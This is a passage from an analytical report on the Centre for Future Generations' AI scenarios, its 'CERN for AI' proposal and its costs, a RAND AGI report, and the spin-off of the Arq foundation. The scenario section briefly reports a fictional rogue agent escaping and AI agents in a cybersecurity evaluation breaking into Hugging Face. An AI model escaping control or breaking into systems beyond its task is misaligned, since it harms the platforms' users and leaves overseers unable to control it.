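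The lack of probabilities becomes a practical problem when an option is expensive. Suppose a secure data centre costs €10 billion, prevents €50 billion of losses in Arms Race and achieves nothing in the other four scenarios. It is worth building only if Arms Race has more than a 20% chance of happening. Officials cannot tell whether it does from a list of scenarios without likelihoods.

One reply is robust decision-making, a method developed largely at the research institute RAND. Analysts run a plan through many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and only then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. In the example, officials would need to agree only on whether the probability of an arms race is above 20%, not on its exact value. They could also redesign the plan to spend €1 billion now on a site and a grid connection, and the other €9 billion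 only once an arms race had begun. The first payment would then be worthwhile at any probability above about 2.4%, provided they could still finish in time.

This reply supports the general approach better than CFG's version, because the calculation requires costs and benefits for each scenario and CFG's scoring doesn't measure either separately. The scoring includes "resource demands" only as one part of implementation difficulty.

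CFG seems to recognise the gap. Its paper *The closing window for AI governance* calls for governments to pair scenarios with "specific, quantified projections". CFG's own project includes two, for the computing power used in the largest training run and for AI's score on a test of research skill. Annual growth in computing power starts at 2.5-fold in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff, and slows over time in both. These projections make the scenarios easier to compare, but CFG derived them from the scenarios, so they are not independent evidence that the scenarios are plausible.

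### The scenarios against events in 2026

CFG finalised the scenarios' content in April 2025, so readers can now compare the early chapters with what happened. But CFG says it revised the published material during a later grant, so a match in the current text is weaker evidence of good foresight than a match in the original would be.

The Plateau scenario has matched events least closely. In it, progress has flattened by late 2026 and companies cannot fund ever-larger models. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. AI shares did fall sharply that autumn, but the largest cloud companies were still on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees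 growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

Takeoff has forecast China's progress more accurately than Big AI has. In Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, while in Takeoff several Chinese developers of open models are only a few months behind by the end of 2025. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

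Arms Race matches real events well on cybersecurity. In mid-2026, the scenario's leading American company shows the government a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. In reality, Anthropic restricted access to a new model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Outsiders could hardly confirm or rule out the scenario's next event, a secret government project known to about 200 people.

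In Diplomacy, CFG set the incident too late and has so far been too optimistic about the response. The scenario's rogue agent escapes in late 2027, and the US president soon asks companies to pause deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR described that August. Four months later, President Trump told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

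The early chapters also do little to help officials tell some scenarios apart. In Big AI, agents have made AI research 50% faster by early 2026. In Takeoff, overall innovation is 1.5 times faster by mid-2026. An official who measured that speed-up could not tell from it whether AI was heading for a commercial oligopoly or for superintelligence. Such measurements are also contested. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt, but a month later its chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

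Events match parts of several scenarios, so officials would do better to track the separate factors than to pick the scenario that seems to be coming true.

### Who has used the scenarios

CFG planned a dashboard for this kind of tracking, linking the scenarios to indicators such as world GDP and unemployment. CFG received $30,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. According to its final report on the grant, dated 30 July 2026, €25,613 arrived after fees and currency conversion. Almost all of it covered 85% of one foresight analyst's salary costs for four months.

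CFG says it developed the modelling and dashboard, but it does not report launching the dashboard. It names *AI Preparedness* as the main output of the project's quantitative side, even though the annex to *AI Preparedness* says that its method "relies on expert judgment rather than quantitative modelling".

In the grant report, CFG also describes interactive sessions and briefings for officials from the Commission, national governments and international organisations. It gives no dates, attendance figures or examples of decisions that changed as a result. CFG had already claimed in its funding appeal that the scenarios "influenced thinking" among such officials. The briefings are good evidence that CFG presented the work to its intended audience, but only CFG's own statements support the claim of influence.

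In its annual report, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says under its entry on the scenarios that the Commission's 2025 foresight report later referred to "some of the thinking around labour impacts of AI". The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) does cite CFG, in a footnote to the words "labour-market disruption", but the footnote is to a separate brief, CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks*. The Commission does not cite the scenarios or attribute any finding or recommendation to CFG. CFG's wording is accurate, but its placement makes the citation look like evidence for the scenarios.

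CFG had also submitted evidence while the Commission was preparing the report, in its *Response to the European Commission's call for evidence*, so it is plausible that officials knew its work. However, the Commission consulted many other bodies.

The evidence of demand for the method is clearer. *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2025), a summary by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), includes the criticism that the Commission's document was closer to a set of intentions than a foresight analysis. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* calls for EU policies to be tested systematically against several divergent scenarios, with a transparent methodology. The Commission promised to explore alternative scenarios from 2026. CFG would not be the only supplier. A parliamentary adviser quoted in its annual report says that "no one else" uses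 foresight for digital policy, but CFG's own methodology cites AI scenarios that the British government had already published.

CFG is also applying scenarios to solar radiation modification through SAFEGEOGOV, an ARIA-funded project it began in June 2025. The scenarios run to 2035, and CFG wants officials to have them before security and commercial interests settle how the world governs the technology.

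## Advanced AI at CFG: from CERN for AI to a separate foundation

In 2023, advanced AI was one of CFG's five programmes. The programme's early publications were mostly short, such as a set of five recommendations for the May 2024 AI summit in South Korea. Over the next two years, the AI team produced two long reports on a "CERN for AI", the five scenarios, a 102-page study of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with RAND Europe, and the twenty policy options.

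Before the spin-out, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* page listed eight people, including the programme's director, Max Reddel, who joined CFG in November 2022. If all eight worked full time, they were just under a quarter of CFG's 35 staff in 2025. This is a rough guide, because one of them was a senior fellow and CFG's annual report does not break down spending by programme.

CERN for AI is the best test of CFG's strategy because CFG asked for a specific budget, legal form and research agenda, which can be compared with what the EU has built.

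### The institution CFG proposed

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, gives European countries equipment that none of them would pay for alone. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the most capable AI models, which they consider too expensive for any single European government or company to develop competitively. They propose an institution that would run three to ten research programmes in parallel on approaches that companies neglect, rather than compete with American companies by copying their methods. One such approach is to build systems with mathematical guarantees that they will stay within set limits.

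*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint the Centre for Future Generations published in January 2025, describes how the proposed institution would run its programmes. A prospective programme director would spend three months refining and defending a plan. The institution's leadership would then assign the programme to a lower or an upper security tier. Most lower-tier programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, as the American defence research agency ARPA does, while upper-tier programmes would nearly always use in-house staff. Each programme would end after five to seven years, and the institution would usually publish its results or license them to companies.

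At least a quarter of computing and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable, compared with the 2% of research budgets that CFG says the AI industry spends on safety. The rest could go to building large models, designing hardware and developing applications such as software to manage power grids.

National governments would control the institution through a board of political representatives. CFG prefers this to a board of scientists because it expects governments to seek influence anyway and wants them to do so openly. The board would decide strategy but leave daily operations to the institution's leadership. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other on when to scale up or release models. Companies could also advise but would have no vote.

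Founding members would include the EU and its close economic partners, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later join as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking as the legal form, an EU body that can combine public and private money. The EU already uses this form for EuroHPC, its supercomputing partnership, which began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

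Security would also depend on the tier. Juijn and colleagues use RAND's scale, on which level 1 stops amateurs and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. They want levels 1 and 2 for open research and levels 3 and 4 for sensitive work. Level 4 stops only standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and a frontier laboratory could easily become a top priority for them. The first report allows for a later move to level 5, but by then someone might already have copied a model.

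### Cost, talent and the comparison with physics

Juijn and colleagues estimate that the institution would cost €31.5 billion over three years, which CFG usually gives as €30-35 billion.

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
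| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Markups of 28% and 15% on the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year each |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

The stated assumptions give an energy bill of about €0.9 billion, not €1.5 billion, but the difference barely affects the total. The chips' lifespan matters more. CFG estimates that they would last four years on average, so the institution would soon have to pay its largest expense again. CFG acknowledges that the initial funding could not sustain the institution indefinitely.

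The plan also became outdated quickly. Juijn and colleagues expected 200,000 superchips to make the institution competitive with leading companies by 2026. In December 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cited American projects of 5 gigawatts each, roughly ten times the size of the proposed European one.

CFG's main reply is that spending too little is riskier than spending a lot. If the best models capture most of the market, a cheap project that produces a mediocre model earns almost nothing. CFG presents a graph of returns against investment, but its numbers are only illustrative, so it restates the assumption without testing it. CFG's more practical reply is that the institution could rent out its computers if the research failed. That would recover some of the money, though less each year as the chips aged.

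CFG also replies that money matters less than it seems. In the blueprint, it cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a developer with relatively few resources can succeed. But CFG's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* says that DeepSeek still needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

Hiring staff for CERN for AI could be harder than building it. It would need 3,000 people, while EuroHPC, whose legal form CFG wants to copy, had only 36 staff after a recruitment drive that fell short of its target, according to EU auditors quoted in CFG's blueprint. CFG replies that EuroHPC chose its own restrictive hiring conditions and that a new body could pay more. Europe also has people to recruit, since 71% of AI researchers who attend graduate school there stay to work. But Juijn and colleagues report that leading companies offer top researchers millions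 of dollars in equity, and CERN for AI's average budget of €500,000 per person would not match that.

The comparison with physics is weakest on this point. Juijn and colleagues write that CERN employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. This is partly because no company runs a rival collider, whereas AI researchers can choose among several rich employers. CFG's design also differs from CERN's in keeping some research secret, seeking commercial revenue and using a different legal form. The comparison mainly supports sharing the cost of expensive equipment, and offers little evidence on whether the institution could win in a commercial market.

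The institution could also make AI less safe by intensifying the race that CFG warns about elsewhere, because CFG wants it eventually to be able to advance the capabilities of the world's most powerful AI systems. CFG replies that the world needs several centres of innovation committed to democratic values, and that its institution would set safety thresholds in advance. Whether this would reduce the danger depends on whether the institution kept funding neglected safety research once its members started asking for competitive products. The 25% minimum would protect some of that research, but it would leave up to three-quarters of the budget for other work.

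### Who put the idea on the agenda

CFG's annual report credits the January 2025 blueprint with having "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". A caption in the same section says that CFG wrote and published the blueprint after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had mentioned the concept in 2024. The dates support the caption:

- **By summer 2024**, others had already proposed similar institutions, at prices from €25 billion to €110 billion. The think tank CEPS published one such proposal, *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in July.
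- **On 18 July 2024**, von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.
- **On 4 September 2024**, CFG published its first report. In its press release, the Center for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), it presented the report as a way to make the Commission's proposal succeed. The same day, The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) described an idea that had already reached the top of the Commission.
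- **In January 2025**, CFG published the blueprint.
- **In April 2025**, the Commission announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as its route to the research council.

CFG's reports therefore cannot have prompted von der Leyen's commitment. Earlier private conversations could have, but CFG has not pointed to any. CFG could also have influenced what happened next, by keeping officials interested or by giving them a design. It says it discussed the idea with EU institutions and national governments between the two reports, and it thanks Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, for her input or feedback on the blueprint.

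CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* makes another claim with the same weakness, that the EU's €200 billion InvestAI plan came "following calls for action from CFG and other organizations". Anyone who had asked for more AI investment beforehand could truthfully say the same.

A better test of influence is whether the EU adopted features that distinguished CFG's proposal from others. Reddel and Pataki wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that previous proposals had "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". CFG wanted a much larger institution that would build its own general-purpose models.

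### What the EU has built so far

When the Commission asked for evidence on its plans for AI in science, CFG recommended making RAISE the research arm of a CERN for AI. It wanted a central hub where leading researchers would work together, and a network of projects across Europe. RAISE would be independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries. It would also become the main user of the public share of computing power in the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

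CFG soon worried that the Commission was trying to do too much at once. It warned in its press release *The RAISE trilemma* that without focus the initiative could end up "being everything and nothing at once". The concern is reasonable, because helping a biologist use existing AI tools requires different staff and equipment from building a new frontier model. However, CFG's own proposal also combined basic research, large models, applications and hardware, and relied on a budget of tens of billions of euros to pursue them together.

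The Commission launched a RAISE pilot in November 2025. According to EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce, it included €75 million for research and doctoral networks and €3 million to connect scientists working with AI. The Commission also aimed to double the EU research programme's annual AI investment to more than €3 billion. That investment covers much more than RAISE, but it is still only about 30% of what CFG's institution would cost each year.

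In October 2026, the Commission added a scheme through which companies and foundations pledge AI models, computing power, data and training to researchers. The first contributors included Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). These donations could help scientists a great deal, but CFG had wanted Europe to develop its own models partly to avoid relying on foreign companies.

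So far, RAISE is closer to the narrower, science-focused proposals that Reddel and Pataki described than to CFG's. It has networks and pledges but no central laboratory with its own frontier models. This is good evidence that the EU has not adopted CFG's main design, though RAISE could still grow into something larger.

A separate project may come closer to CFG's proposal for CERN for AI. In its commentary *Frontier AI initiative*, CFG welcomed a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for what it called the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative, due to launch in early 2026. CFG asked for a clear mission, shared resources, strong security, capable leadership and agile governance, all of which it had also wanted for CERN for AI.

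### The AGI report

Negele and colleagues published their report through RAND Europe on 16 December 2025, with co-authors from several universities and research institutes. RAND says it peer-reviews its research reports, an outside check that CFG's self-published work usually lacks. The report defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans "at most economically useful cognitive work", and concludes that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

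They base this window on a review of about 300 sources, including two collections of forecasts. The older one, a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, covers "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The combined estimates from formal models gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030 and 27% by 2050, while those from people's judgements gave it 25% and 57%. Both sets of estimates reach 50% only after 2040.

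The case for the earlier window therefore depends on newer forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the typical estimate in 2020 put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024, forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, even though their definition also required robotics. Negele and colleagues have good reason to give newer forecasts more weight, since the Epoch review came before several major advances. But they do not give a formula for turning the forecasts into a window or say how likely AGI is to arrive within it.

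They then ask whether anything is likely to stop progress before AGI. Each year, the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fivefold, and better algorithms had been making each unit of computing roughly three times as effective, for about a 15-fold annual increase in "effective compute". Developers had already used most of the good text on the internet, which was the most obvious constraint on data. Newer models partly avoid this by attempting problems many times and learning from the answers that a checker marks as correct.

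Electricity and investment could also slow progress, but the paper identifies no constraint that would clearly stop it before 2030. This makes early AGI harder to dismiss but does not show that more computing power will be enough to produce it. Automatic checking works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Much economically useful work, such as negotiating a contract or managing a team, has no such test.

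CFG also argues that Europe is not ready. In its summary, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%, compared with roughly 75% for the US. European start-ups attract 6% of global AI venture funding, and European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, but using it could provoke other governments.

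The paper recommends that the Commission president request an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A senior political figure with technical credibility would lead the work and deliver the report within about six months. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its societies should prepare, and how it could support international stability.

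This is a more cautious request than CERN for AI. In the blueprint, CFG had written that Europe "cannot afford to spend years commissioning policy research". In the AGI report, some of the same researchers warn that premature investment could be very costly and want a six-month study of which capabilities Europe should own and which it could buy from partners. That is much shorter than the years of research the blueprint warned against, and it might well be the better first step. But asking for the study means that they no longer treat the case for one large institution as settled.

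CFG later said that preparing for AGI had become "a mainstream priority across the European institutions", but it did not name an institution that had commissioned the report. In April 2026, it published its own list of preparedness policies.

### The move to Arq

CFG announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that its advanced AI work would move to a new foundation, but gave no date. The move had begun by early June 2026, when the Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe* event listed David Janků, a team member, as working at Arq, the new foundation. Reddel leads Arq, which is financially and operationally independent of CFG.

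CFG's board justified the split by arguing that such a fast-moving field deserved its own institution. This is plausible, especially as AI had already become CFG's most visible work. CFG did not mention money, but the split came after a year in which it spent far more than it earned and nearly exhausted its main reserve. Moving a large team to a separately funded body would ease the financial pressure, whether or not the board considered this.

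Daan Juijn became Arq's director of research and Alex Petropoulos its chief of staff, according to the Brussels AGI Collective's *Europe 2031* event page. Reddel and Janků also moved to Arq, so CFG still has the reports but has lost at least four of the five people who wrote the blueprint, its best-known AI proposal.

Juijn and Petropoulos then helped write *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word story published on 11 June 2026. Its central character works at the European Commission and struggles to persuade her bosses to take AI seriously. By March 2031 in the story, Europe has almost lost the ability to decide its own future. Juijn said the aim was to "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

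Europe 2031 is not an official Arq publication. Its authors took part in a personal capacity, and Arq paid only for limited costs such as a website and translation. The project took no money from the AI industry, though one co-author, Michiel Bakker, is a researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Europe 2031's *About* page. Europe 2031 warns that advanced AI could, in the worst cases, lead to human extinction, a more direct warning than anything in CFG's 2025 plan.

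*Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that the story warns against dependence on America but recommends building data centres with American companies. A site in Ireland or the Netherlands would still run American models on American chips. European ownership would give governments some control over the buildings and electricity, but not over the supply of new chips or models. CERN for AI would have reduced this problem by developing European models, but it would still have spent €13 billion on chips from an American company.

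### What CFG kept

CFG still works on AI, but it now asks how much an AI system should decide for itself, in what circumstances, and who should oversee it. Its examples range from welfare eligibility to military targeting. A welfare office could use AI to sort applications, recommend decisions for an official to review, or reject people automatically. The same software might be acceptable for sorting applications but dangerous if it rejects people automatically.

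CFG also kept its Enforcement Tracker, which covers EU laws on data protection, online platforms, digital competition and AI. The two projects complement each other. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions made solely by machines, so enforcement records could help show whether officials really review a system's recommendations or simply approve them.

This work needs much less public money than CERN for AI, and its results should be easier to check. CFG could identify a poorly enforced rule, recommend a change and see whether regulators acted on it. AI is also less prominent in CFG's public announcements than it was. Since the spin-out, the items in CFG's news list have covered neurotechnology, climate interventions and a new board member, and none has been specifically about AI.
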